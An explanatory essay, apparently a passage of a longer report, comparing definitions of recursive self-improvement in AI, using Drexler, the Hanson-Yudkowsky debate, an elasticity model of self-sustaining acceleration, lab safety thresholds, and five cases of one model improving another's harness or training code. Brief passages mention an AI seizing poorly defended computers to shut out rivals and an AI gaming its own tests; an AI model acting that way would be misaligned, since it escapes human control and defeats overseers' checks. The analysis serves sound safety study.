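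The best reason for drawing the line at full autonomy is that human labour, which has limited every technology so far, then stops limiting the pace. If people must do 10% of the work and AI does the rest instantly, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. If people must do only 1%, the limit is a hundred times, and if they need do nothing, their labour sets no limit. So the last few percent of automation can matter far more than the first fifty, which by the same arithmetic can only double the speed. Cotra expects that at parity in AI research, the equivalent of millions of researchers would be working on AI instead of thousands. Compute might still hold progress back, and whether progress would then speed up by itself is a separate question.

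The main objection to this definition is that progress could compound well before AI can build its successor without people. Under Favaro and Clark's definition, a lab that works ten times as fast, with people doing a tenth of the work, hasn't begun RSI. Favaro and Clark themselves write that a conservative reading of the evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never develops good research judgement, and they think people will most likely go on setting the direction. METR similarly criticised Anthropic's February report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

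The objection is right about what the definition leaves out, but the companies' figures don't show that gains are compounding yet. A lab that becomes 1.8 times as fast by adopting AI has had one speedup. That speedup compounds only if the faster work leads to AI that speeds the lab up again. Clark assumes this second step in describing the prosaic version, and rising code output is weak evidence for it.

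Full autonomy is a useful threshold to watch for, but a poor way to define recursive self-improvement. Favaro and Clark's definition would include an AI that slowly built one slightly better successor and then got no further. It would exclude a company whose models designed and ran every experiment, each generation faster than the last, if an engineer still had to choose which results to use in the next model.

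## The process definition: the whole research system is what improves

The process definition easily covers a company whose models run every experiment while an engineer still picks which results to use, because it counts the engineer as part of the system that improves.

Under the process definition, a research system improves recursively when improvements made in one cycle raise its capacity for further improvement, no matter which AI system, person or tool carries them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines recursive improvement in almost these words, and allows the improving system to be a mixture of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers. Giving AI more of the work isn't enough on its own to meet this definition. But it is met if a model cleans up some training data, the lab trains a better model on it, and that model catches mistakes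 in experiments that the engineers used to miss, because the first model's work has then made the lab better at research.

### Drexler's account

The most developed case for looking at the whole process is K. Eric Drexler's. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, began with how people actually make AI. The work consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as designing training algorithms, building benchmarks and searching for better network designs. None of them needs a system that can do everything. His argument then runs as follows:

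1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all human tasks, bit by bit.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up the rest of AI research, bit by bit.

Drexler offered the first step as a hypothesis for anyone who takes advanced AI seriously, and readers who think some kinds of research will always need people can reject it. The process is recursive because the tools are themselves products of AI research. In 2017, for instance, researchers used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts, to discover new network components and new rules for adjusting a network's weights. Better AI research can produce better programs for making such discoveries. People still had to define what the programs searched through, and Drexler expected fundamental ideas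 to depend on human insight for some time. Even so, progress per hour of human work could keep rising without any obvious limit, and no single system would ever have to rewrite itself.

Drexler thought engineers had good reasons to keep it that way. The developer of a self-driving car can pool the experience of a whole fleet, millions of miles a day, train an improved driving system centrally, test it, and send it to every car. The software in the car doesn't need to contain the software that trains it. Drexler accepted that people may find it natural to call this "self modification" if new code automatically replaces the old, but only if they count the updating process as part of the system. Counting it that way doesn't make any part of the system simpler. Putting all the skills of an AI lab into one agent would be harder than leaving them in separate systems, and he saw no performance advantage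 that would justify the effort.

That last claim is a forecast, and the process definition doesn't depend on it. Drexler wanted to show that AI could advance very fast without risky self-modifying agents. Someone could agree with him that the research system is what improves and still expect companies to build highly integrated agents.

In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, a later essay, Drexler acknowledges that language models have brought a more integrated kind of generality. They write code, use tools and help train other models. He doesn't think this undermines the account, because coordinating tools is just another task that a mixture of general and specialised systems can do.

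The essay calls the mechanism friction reduction. Training a neural network requires gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error. Researchers once derived the gradient formulas by hand for each family of models. Theano, an early software library, automated this, which let many more people experiment with new designs. Tuning a model's training settings now takes less computation too, because methods that choose each trial based on earlier results often need about a tenth as much as testing every combination on a grid. Each reduction in friction lets researchers run experiments that were impractical before, and some of those experiments lead to better tools. Drexler expects relaxing any one bottleneck to bring only incremental change, but breaking all of them to bring a revolution.

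He concludes that AI already improves recursively. The examples make this plausible, but they only show savings on individual tasks. They don't establish how much of the gain leads to better tools for AI research, or how often the saved time is lost to waiting at the next bottleneck.

Drexler also doesn't call this process recursive *self*-improvement. He reserves that phrase for what he calls the "legacy view", in which a single entity modifies itself. Anyone who uses the name for the whole research process has to explain what "self" refers to.

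### What "self" can mean for a process

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, uses RSI in the process sense. It treats the "self" as purely structural, meaning only that the process feeds back into itself, and adds that "recursive auto-improvement" would do equally well as a name. On this reading, the improver and the recipient don't have to share weights, a lineage or an owner.

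They describe three routes for the feedback, named with terms from human evolution. The genetic route runs through code and designs, including training algorithms, network architectures and chips. Improvement by this route is the narrowest idea of RSI and the one most people have in mind.

The memetic route is improvement through data. The data can be anything an AI produces that saves later effort, such as a proof, a software tool or a worked answer, whether the same system or a different one reuses it. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, shows how data alone can sustain a loop of improvement. Its network suggests promising moves, a search looks ahead and finds better ones, and the network is then trained to suggest those directly, so the next search starts from better suggestions. AlphaZero reached superhuman play this way without any change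 to its design, though it improved only at board games.

On the cooperative route, agents divide up the work and specialise, then put the resources this saves into more agents and finer specialisation. Genewein and colleagues' human example is Einstein, who couldn't have developed general relativity while also growing his own food. They are least sure of this route. Groups of AI agents today often gain by working in parallel, with little real specialisation, so there may not be much of a feedback loop yet.

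The structural reading can include gains that pass between companies. When a company trains its model on a competitor's outputs (case 5), or a harness moves to another company's model (case 4), one AI's work has saved effort in building another. Neither is recursive on that basis alone. The gain continues if the second company's engineers use the improved model to build the next one, but not if the company uses it only to answer customers' questions about parcels.

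The process definition still requires a choice between looking at one company's research process and looking at the whole field's. A gain that goes to a competitor leaves the first company's process but stays within the field's. The field is the natural unit if most gains spread quickly, but if companies keep most of their gains, each company is better treated as a separate loop.

### Would AI projects share their gains?

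Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 about gains passing between AI projects, in what seems to be the earliest sustained debate on the subject. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts.

Hanson started with ordinary tools, saying that one type of tool "aids" another if people use it to improve the other. Aid can go in a circle, with A helping to improve B, B helping to improve C, and C helping to improve A. A set of tools improves especially fast when the circle is short and each tool helps the next a lot. Such bursts usually run out quickly, and Hanson counted no more than three in history that had substantially changed how fast the world economy grew. He then imagined UberTool, a company that finds a promising circle and keeps its main improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries, and asked what would persuade an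 investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

Hanson's real-world comparison was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to create tools that would help people create better tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson could hardly imagine a better start for an UberTool. Yet the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thought this was because a useful tool takes thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users, so a project that worked alone would have to supply them all itself.

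He also listed factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. Leaks of information narrow the gap, because others copy whatever works. Shared standards make a leak easier to use. Firms that buy from one another pass on some of their gains, and firms that own large shares in one another have less reason to keep secrets. Other factors widen the gap, such as early wins that make later wins easier, or a product whose quality depends on a few crucial choices. Hanson thought information had become much leakier over history, and he took that as a good sign for the next big innovation.

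Yudkowsky accepted the factors on Hanson's list but expected AI to be different. He thought AI projects might use very different designs and so share fewer standards. Engelbart and other scientists broadly wanted the same things, so they could share inventions like the mouse, but projects with different values that are racing for a single enormous prize have much less reason to cooperate. Some resources are also hard to share. Many people can use a good design at once, but an AI that took over poorly defended computers could keep other AIs out.

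Yudkowsky gave most weight to early wins that bring further wins, and to what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round. He thought these explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart hadn't. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him as expecting a "fast, local increase in capability", within weeks or hours. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity and didn't see why AIs should build on early wins any better than human teams of toolmakers.

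Much of this disagreement depends on how quickly a project uses its own gains and how quickly others can copy them. Suppose each round of improvement makes a project 10% more capable, and its rivals copy every gain after six months but make none of their own. If a round takes a month, the leader stays about 1.8 times as capable as its rivals. If a round takes a week, it stays about 12 times as capable, even though rivals still copy each gain after six months. Yudkowsky's scenario requires short rounds. Hanson's point about Engelbart is a reason to doubt the 10%, since a closed project might gain much less from each round than one that draws on a whole community.

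Developments since then support parts of both positions. Theano's effect on the field is the kind of widely shared gain Hanson expected, and Drexler's account relies on many such gains. Musk's claim that each xAI model is built by the one before it describes the kind of internal reuse Yudkowsky had in mind, though people are still involved and the process takes far longer than weeks. Some kinds of gain can also be copied faster than others. Anyone can use a published method. A company can keep its model's weights secret, but the model's outputs can still reveal a good deal. Representing these differences requires a model with several research actors, such as Burtsev's, instead of a single loop.

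### Does all technology qualify?

Hanson's circle of tools doesn't need to contain any AI. A compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions a machine can run, can compile the next version of itself. Engineers design new chips with software that runs on existing chips, and machinists use lathes to make parts for better lathes. If it doesn't matter what carries an improvement, all of these meet the definition. Perhaps technology as a whole does too, in which case "recursive self-improvement" means the same thing as technological progress.

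Limiting the term to AI still leaves it very broad. Thickstun's remark in the Los Angeles Times that models have helped build their successors for years was about models in "supportive roles". He added that attempts to have models train and improve new AI systems had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. If this counts as RSI, then RSI began some time ago with little effect, and the term is of little use for describing what might be about to change.

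One way to narrow the definition is to require that AI do the improving, which rules out the lathe and the ordinary compiler. One reason for this requirement is that AI is both a worker and the product in AI research, so improving the product also improves a worker. By contrast, a compiler that speeds up training doesn't improve when the model does, unless somebody uses the model to work on the compiler.

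The requirement has some odd results, though. It would exclude automatic gradient calculation, Drexler's opening example, because that is software that applies calculus, and he uses "AI" for products of deep learning. Yet it would include a model that completed one line of a training script. And a change that cuts training time by 10% helps the next model equally whether a person or an AI wrote it.

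A stricter approach would require measurable evidence that better AI made research more productive and that the extra research produced better AI again. Sienicki and Sienicki separate these claims from the claim that AI assists research, which is much easier to establish. This requirement excludes the single line of code, whose effect would be far too small to detect, but it doesn't exclude chips and compilers, which could have measurable returns.

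It is also hard to meet, and the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI don't meet it. A strict reader would have to leave most current claims of RSI undecided, including Drexler's, and the evidence seems to justify that.

The remaining option is to accept that RSI comes in degrees, as Genewein and colleagues do. They write that weak loops, which still need people, are arguably already running. Their examples include automated searches for network designs and AI-assisted chip design, and they expect the most dramatic effects if the loop becomes fully autonomous. Hanson's circle suggests that the degrees could measure how long a gain takes to come back and how large it is when it does. Thickstun can then be right that the process is years old, and it would still be news if the loop became ten times stronger. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, similarly told the AP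 that the important thing is that the work gets faster as AI does more of it.

Without a scale, however, treating RSI as a matter of degree makes it too easy to claim. A company could claim to have achieved RSI because its engineers use a coding assistant. The size of the return provides a scale, and requiring the improver to be AI excludes compilers and lathes. The process definition works best with both additions. RSI then happens when AI's contribution to research leads to better AI that contributes more, and the measured return is its strength. Thickstun's examples would count as weak RSI if someone could measure a return, and otherwise as AI assistance.

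A loop can meet this definition and still slow down. Genewein and colleagues think self-improvement might fizzle out fairly quickly, particularly if researchers can't produce good tests as fast as the AI improves. Whether each round brings more progress than the last depends on how strongly research output responds to better AI, which economists express as an elasticity.

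## The acceleration definition: ask whether progress feeds itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that some definitions of RSI would cover almost any technology in history, while Favaro and Clark's covers only full automation. Tom Cunningham, who compiled the 28 definitions, and his eight co-authors set the term aside to avoid arguing over its meaning. They use elasticities to ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up with no growth in what people put into it. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. If 10% more researchers produce 5% more progress, the elasticity of progress with respect to researchers is about 0.5.

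This can serve as a new definition of RSI, though they don't present it as one. It replaces the question of what "self" means with a question about growth rates, which researchers can at least try to measure.

### Four terms that people run together

Cunningham and colleagues separate four ideas that often go by the name RSI. The examples in the table are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
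| Feedback loop | What a system produces today becomes one of its inputs tomorrow | Engineers use a model to write part of the next model's training code |
| R&D automatability | AI can, on its own, make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at the same cost | A lab could hand its research to AI, but regulation makes it keep its researchers |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI is enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute | A lab with the same staff and chips gains 10 points on a capability scale one year and 12 the next |
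| Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time | Nothing physical can do this, but the equations in some models do |

AI has long been part of feedback loops, so finding another is unsurprising. In these terms, Good's 1965 paper inferred an intelligence explosion directly from automatability.

### How the model works

The model builds on one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe innovation in general. Its central quantity is *A*, which for AI means algorithmic efficiency. If developers learn to train an equally capable AI system with half the compute, *A* has doubled. Better algorithms have cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by a factor of about 700.

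Researchers add to *A* at a rate *Ȧ*, which depends on the number of researchers and on *A* itself. Past discoveries can make new ones easier, by providing better tools, or harder, because researchers have already found the easy improvements. The elasticity of *Ȧ* with respect to *A* measures the net effect.

With the number of researchers fixed, growth speeds up only if this elasticity is above 1. If it is 0.8, doubling *A* raises *Ȧ* by a factor of only 1.74. Each year's improvement is larger in absolute terms, but the growth rate, *Ȧ/A*, falls by 13%. If the elasticity is 1.2, doubling *A* raises *Ȧ* by a factor of 2.3 and the growth rate rises by 15%. Economists who have studied farming, semiconductors and other industries find values well below 1, which is why steady progress in those industries has taken more and more research.

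AI adds a second route from *A* to *Ȧ*. More efficient algorithms, together with training compute, produce higher AI capability, *C*. More capable AI then helps researchers find new algorithms:

*A* → *C* → *Ȧ* → *A*

To find the strength of this route, one multiplies the elasticities along it. Suppose a 1% rise in *A* raises *C* by 2%, and each 1% rise in *C* raises *Ȧ* by 0.4%. The route then contributes 0.8. Writing *ε*(*Y*, *X*) for the elasticity of *Y* with respect to *X*, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic efficiency is:

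*ε*(*Ȧ*, *A*) + *ε*(*Ȧ*, *C*) × *ε*(*C*, *A*) > 1

If the direct elasticity in the example is 0.1, the total is 0.9 and growth slows. If AI then becomes somewhat more useful in research, so that each 1% increase in capability raises *Ȧ* by 0.5%, the total becomes 1.1 and growth speeds up.

If the total stayed at 1.1, the solution to the equations would reach infinity in finite time. But elasticities change as research goes on, so a lab could enter a period of self-sustaining acceleration and later leave it.

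### Why full automation doesn't guarantee it

The condition sets no requirement for how much of the work AI does. Progress can slow down even at a lab where AI does all the research. This happens if, for example, algorithms that are 10% more efficient give the lab 5% more effective research effort, but finding further improvements at the same pace now takes 8% more effort.

Other inputs can also hold back a fully automated lab. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If better AI researchers propose twice as many experiments but the lab has the same chips, most of the new proposals will have to wait. Data can be a bottleneck too. Better filtering of training text is probably a one-time gain, whereas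 AI might be able to keep producing practice problems for later stages of training more or less indefinitely.

A less obvious problem is that algorithmic progress may itself depend on growing compute. Some training methods help only in very large runs. In the extreme case, better algorithms would raise capability only up to a limit set by the available compute, and a lab that stopped buying chips would eventually stall however good its researchers were. Cunningham and colleagues take this possibility seriously because other researchers have found that past progress was much faster at large scale. They also offer a more optimistic explanation, that researchers looked for methods suited to ever larger runs because they expected compute to keep growing, and might have looked for different methods if it had been fixed. This is hard to settle with historical data, because training compute has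 grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010.

Self-sustaining acceleration can also begin before full automation. The definition holds human labour fixed but doesn't require it to be zero, so it can cover a company that fails the successor definition only because an engineer still picks the results.

### Is it happening now?

To put numbers into the condition, Cunningham and colleagues combine people, AI researchers and experimental compute into a single quantity, research effort or *R*. The condition then becomes a product of three terms:

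return to research × *ε*(*R*, *C*) × *ε*(*C*, *A*) > 1

1. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They take both as roughly tripling each year, so the ratio is about 1. In the long run, 10% more effort supports algorithms that are about 10% more efficient.
2. The elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency is about 6.5. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale, and define *C* as the exponential of the index. In plainer terms, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The estimate comes from how scores rise with training compute, on the assumption that better algorithms and more compute are interchangeable.
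3. The response of research effort to capability is the term they can't estimate well. They therefore work out how large it would have to be, which is 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

Acceleration would thus be self-sustaining if each extra point of capability made AI research about 15% more productive. The extra research would make algorithms about 15% more efficient, which would add another point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

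The comparison figure of 9% comes from a rough calculation. It starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's coding agent, when studies hadn't established that AI sped up engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise spread evenly over 16 points compounds at 9% a point. Meeting the condition would have required a roughly tenfold rise over the same 16 points. At 9%, each point of capability speeds up research enough to add a bit more than half a point, so each gain's effect shrinks with each round.

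Cunningham and colleagues call the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* treats a true fourfold acceleration of labour as very unlikely. Labour is also only one input to research, so total research effort rises by less than staff productivity. Both problems make the 9% figure too high, which strengthens the conclusion that the condition isn't met.

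Other problems could push the estimate the other way. The fourfold figure is for Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are the gap between two other models. More importantly, 9% is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. If the first eight points had brought no gain and the last eight the whole fourfold gain, the recent return would be 19% a point, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

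The threshold is uncertain as well. Published estimates of algorithmic progress vary a great deal, partly because some cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and others cover the whole development process. Keeping the other assumptions and changing only this one gives:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Productivity gain needed per point |
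|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Pretraining at the largest scale | 18% |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 15% |
| 10 times | The whole process | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% would be enough. But research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, so this doesn't mean acceleration is already self-sustaining. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

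Older studies offer another way to estimate the missing term. They imply that one extra point of capability is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more AI researchers. How much this helps depends on those AI researchers' share of research, which we can approximate by their share of research spending. Even with the 30% figure, AI researchers would have to account for about half of research spending before a point was worth 15%. Nobody outside the companies knows the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with staff and experiments. This makes even 9% look generous, though the studies are out of date and used different tasks and models.

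On balance, the evidence suggests that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining, but changing one uncertain input can reverse that conclusion. Better measurements of past algorithmic progress would help, as would figures from AI companies on how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour.

### Narrow capabilities and growth spurts

So far, *C* has stood for capability in general, but only the capabilities that help AI research feed back into algorithms and drive the loop. A model could become much better at speeding up training code without becoming any better at planning hospital shifts. Cunningham and colleagues call the first kind of capability narrow and the second, which economic output depends on, broad.

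Algorithms could therefore improve faster and faster while the wider economy barely changed. For broad capability to accelerate too, the condition needs an extra term for how the response of broad capability to better algorithms changes as algorithms improve. Economists call this a superelasticity. Suppose the loop adds up to 1.2, but broad capability becomes less and less responsive, making the extra term −0.3. Algorithmic efficiency then accelerates, but broad capability doesn't, because its total is only 0.9.

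This could easily happen, because AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer. A lab can measure in minutes whether new training code is faster, but it takes far longer to find out whether a model gives good advice about running a business. But narrow research could also lead to a general advance, such as a method that lets models learn new tasks from very few examples, and the gains would then spread.

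AI is also better at improving some parts of training than others. Suppose a training run uses 50 units of compute to generate practice attempts and 50 to update the weights. If AI cuts the compute for generating attempts tenfold, the whole run uses 55 units instead of 100. Another tenfold cut brings the total down only to 50.5. Progress that looked self-sustaining then stalls, unless AI also improves the weight updates. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt.

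A spurt can also end because a component reaches its limit. If the low-level routines that run on the chips already use half the chips' capacity, research can make them at most twice as fast. In case 3, a model speeds up the code that trains its successor. If the speedup comes from such routines, it may be large and useful without leading to further gains.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which progress gets harder as researchers approach the limits of their current methods. A period of self-amplification ends when the remaining problems become hard enough, and a scientific breakthrough can start another. So a few years of accelerating progress wouldn't show that the acceleration will continue.

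### The thresholds AI companies use

OpenAI and Anthropic both have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two, one of which is called "High." A model reaches High if its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Models at this level require stronger security.

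The "Critical" level applies to a model "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". OpenAI considers a model to have reached this level if it is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

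This wording is due to change, as OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was still applying the existing version on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, a separate category.

Anthropic uses a lower multiple. SiliconANGLE quotes its threshold as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". The company has concluded that it hasn't reached this threshold, but says it is less confident of that than before.

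*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the Critical threshold comes too late. If "several months" means six, a lab working at five times the 2024 pace would make two and a half years' worth of progress before the threshold applied. OpenAI also hasn't defined a generational improvement or explained how to compare one with another. The essay proposes instead that development halt when AI can complete tasks that take a skilled person two months, as measured by METR. That would be easier to check, but it measures a model's capability without identifying the cause.

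The companies' thresholds have a related gap. OpenAI's wording requires the model to cause the improvement, but includes no method for separating the model's contribution from the effects of new chips, staff or data. A company that bought five times as much compute might release models much faster with the same research methods. The framework also doesn't specify whose systems must improve, so it is unclear whether the threshold would apply if another company used OpenAI's model to achieve the fivefold speedup on its own systems.

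Anthropic has tried to establish the source of at least one gain, the jump in capability that came with Mythos. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of that jump, quotes the company as confident that the gains it could identify came from human research. Anthropic had interviewed the people involved to check that AI hadn't given them significant help. Interviews are a better way to find the cause than inferring it from the speed of progress, but they depend on people's accounts of their own work, and Anthropic didn't share details of the advances. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined Anthropic's February report, drew partly on unpublished results of the company's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, so readers without access to those results can't check the judgement.

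Even with perfect attribution, these thresholds wouldn't test for self-sustaining acceleration, because they measure how fast research goes, while the acceleration definition depends on whether better AI speeds it up further. A lab could pass Anthropic's threshold through a single speedup that never compounds, and a lab could meet the definition while its pace was only 10% above normal. Burtsev argues more generally that fast growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification.

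Redwood Research estimates that if the fourfold productivity figure were real, AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast, close to Anthropic's doubling. But Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the same fourfold rise would give a feedback loop only a little over half as strong as it would need to be for progress to feed itself.

OpenAI has since proposed a different approach in *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November. Its industry-wide thresholds would rest largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model would reach a threshold whether its gains came from people, an earlier model or a competitor's model. This avoids the problem of attribution but gives no warning that progress has begun to feed itself.

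### What becomes of the "self"

The main advantage of the acceleration definition is that nobody has to decide whether a model and its successor are the same system. In case 3, one would measure how much the faster training code improves the next model and how much that model then speeds up research. The answer doesn't change if the successor has a different architecture or if people did half the work.

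But the definition still depends on which inputs count as outside ones, so part of the old problem remains. If a company trains its model on a competitor's outputs (case 5), the data is an outside input for that company but a product of the loop for the AI industry as a whole. In Burtsev's model, gains that companies pass to each other can make the whole field self-amplifying even if no company would be on its own. So the answer to "is AI progress self-sustaining?" can differ between Anthropic and the industry. Comparing 9% with 15% mixes the two levels, because the 15% threshold is based on industry-wide growth rates and the 9% on a survey of Anthropic's staff.

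Compute raises the same difficulty. The basic condition holds compute fixed, but AI companies sell access to their models and spend some of the revenue on chips to train better ones. Cunningham and colleagues include this route in a fuller version of the model, where progress could accelerate even if AI contributed little to research. They expect this route to be slower than the research loop. It is debatable whether it should count as AI improving itself, since a company that made successful video games could also spend the profits on better ones.

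Feedback can also matter before the total passes the threshold of 1. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, whose numbers are illustrative, feedback too weak to sustain itself still cuts the time AI takes to reach a very high level of capability from 96 years to 74.

The acceleration definition also leaves out who controls the process. Two labs could have exactly the same elasticities even if engineers in one choose the experiments, understand the results and can stop a training run, while in the other AI does all of this and the engineers approve whatever it proposes. The definition treats the labs alike, but the difference is central to many people's worries about RSI, including OpenAI's. One goal in OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* is to find ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop, and the company can't judge whether it has succeeded by measuring how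 fast the loop runs.

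## When one system improves another's tools or training code

When one AI system improves another, the first is usually no better afterwards. The work can still be part of RSI under each of the four definitions, but only if both systems belong to something larger that improves as a result, such as a lineage, a company's research effort or the whole field. The definitions differ on what that larger thing can be and how it must improve.

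### Three points of disagreement

| Definition | What the "self" is | Must the gain return to the improver? | Must it improve the ability to improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | The agent or, on a broader reading, its lineage | Yes, to the agent or its lineage | Yes, by changing the improvement procedure |
| Successor | The lineage | No, a better successor is enough | No |
| Process | A company's research effort, or the field's | Yes, to the research effort | Yes, by any means |
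| Acceleration | Everything except outside inputs | Yes, as faster research | Yes, by enough to keep growth speeding up |

The things that could count as the "self" in self-improvement are nested. A model's weights are part of an agent, the agent may be part of a lineage, a company may own several lineages, and many companies make up the field. A gain that passes outside one level often stays within the next. For instance, when OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to help post-train Luna, the gain passed from Sol to Luna but stayed within OpenAI.

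None of the four definitions limits self-improvement to changes in a model's weights, but some researchers apply that limit to their own work, as Zelikman and colleagues did with STOP. That was a cautious choice, but as a general rule it would exclude an agent that rewrote everything around its model and became far better at finding improvements.

The successor definition is the most permissive about what a gain has to do. If an AI, with no help from people, builds a successor that is better at everything except AI research, the successor definition covers the gain, at least for one generation. The other three definitions don't, because the new model doesn't help anyone make the next improvement.

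### Six questions to ask of a gain

These differences lead to six questions. Logs and code histories can usually answer the first three, while the others depend on what happens later.

1. Who made the change? The answer should include the model, the harness it ran in, and any people who took part. If people did some of the building, the gain fails the successor definition straight away.
2. Which component changed? The component determines when the gain takes effect and how easily it can reach another model.
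3. Who benefits? There can be several recipients, and the improver may or may not be one of them.
4. Does the change persist? A good answer disappears when the conversation ends, unless someone saves it as training data. A gain that leaves nothing behind can't feed a later round.
5. Does it make the recipient a better improver? A higher score on ordinary tasks doesn't settle this.
6. Is there a return path? It isn't enough that one is possible. Without an actual route back, the gain ends with the recipient, and repeating the transfer doesn't create a loop.

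The fifth question is easy to get wrong because a system that does its tasks better can be mistaken for a better improver. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the two abilities separately by varying which model edited a harness and which model used it. Models that were much better at the tasks were little or no better at editing. Edits by the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, helped about as much as those by Claude Opus 4.6.

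This weakens, but doesn't refute, the argument by supporters of the Darwin Gödel Machine that an agent that is better at coding should also be better at editing itself. Lin and colleagues compared different models, not earlier and later versions of one agent. Their models also edited prompts, memories and reusable skills, while the Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own code.

One project can also produce two gains that need to be classified separately. Live Science describes A-Evolve-Training, a system that spent four rounds testing ways to train a language model with 30 billion parameters. The model's benchmark performance rose modestly, and the system used its results to change how it approached later experiments. The model is a separate system, so only the change in how A-Evolve-Training experiments could meet the strict definition.

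### Verdicts on the five cases

In cases 4 and 5, company A's model is the source of the gain and company B's model is the recipient.

| Case | Strict | Successor | Process | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An agent edits its own harness | Yes, if it gets better at finding later improvements | No, the model is the same | Yes, if the agent then contributes more to AI research | Contributes, if the agent does AI research |
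| 2. A stronger model edits a weaker model's harness | No, unless there is a return path | No | Yes, if the weaker model then contributes more to AI research | Contributes, if the weaker model does AI research |
| 3. A model speeds up the code that trains its successor | Yes for the lineage, no for the model alone | No, if people do part of the work | Yes, if the successor contributes more to AI research | Contributes, but one speedup isn't enough |
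| 4. B runs a harness developed with A's model | No | No | For the field, yes if B's agent contributes more to AI research; for A alone, no | For the field, contributes on the same condition; for B alone, an outside input |
| 5. B trains its model on outputs of A's model | No | No | As in case 4 | As in case 4 |

The last column has no plain yes because self-sustaining acceleration is a property of a whole loop, not of a single change.

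Case 1 is a "no" under the successor definition only by the convention that a successor has its own weights. The convention is reasonable because companies don't normally call an old model with better tools its own successor, and Favaro and Clark write about AI that develops a new model. The objection that a model in a new harness is a new AI system still has some force, since the choice of harness can make a sixfold difference in how well the same model does on a benchmark.

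In case 2, the return path could be ordinary. If the weaker model is cheap to run, the company might use it to screen proposed experiments for the team building the stronger model's successor. A better harness would make the screening more accurate, so the team would waste less compute and the stronger model's lineage would benefit.

Case 3 divides people most, and even a single writer can give it two verdicts. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a practitioner's blog post that shares its title with Yudkowsky's, begins with a strict definition, under which a lasting change must also improve the ability to produce later improvements. It then describes how AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes and tests programs, sped up a routine used to train the company's Gemini models. The post calls a model that improves the code that trains it "the recursive loop in a single sentence", but concludes that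 nobody has reached RSI yet. The first verdict fits the lineage, whose training procedure did get faster. The second follows from an extra condition, that the system must also learn to set itself harder tests without being able to cheat on them.

Even for a lineage, the answer in case 3 is "yes" only if the change still counts despite engineers' involvement. Zhou and colleagues' rule would disqualify the change because of that involvement.

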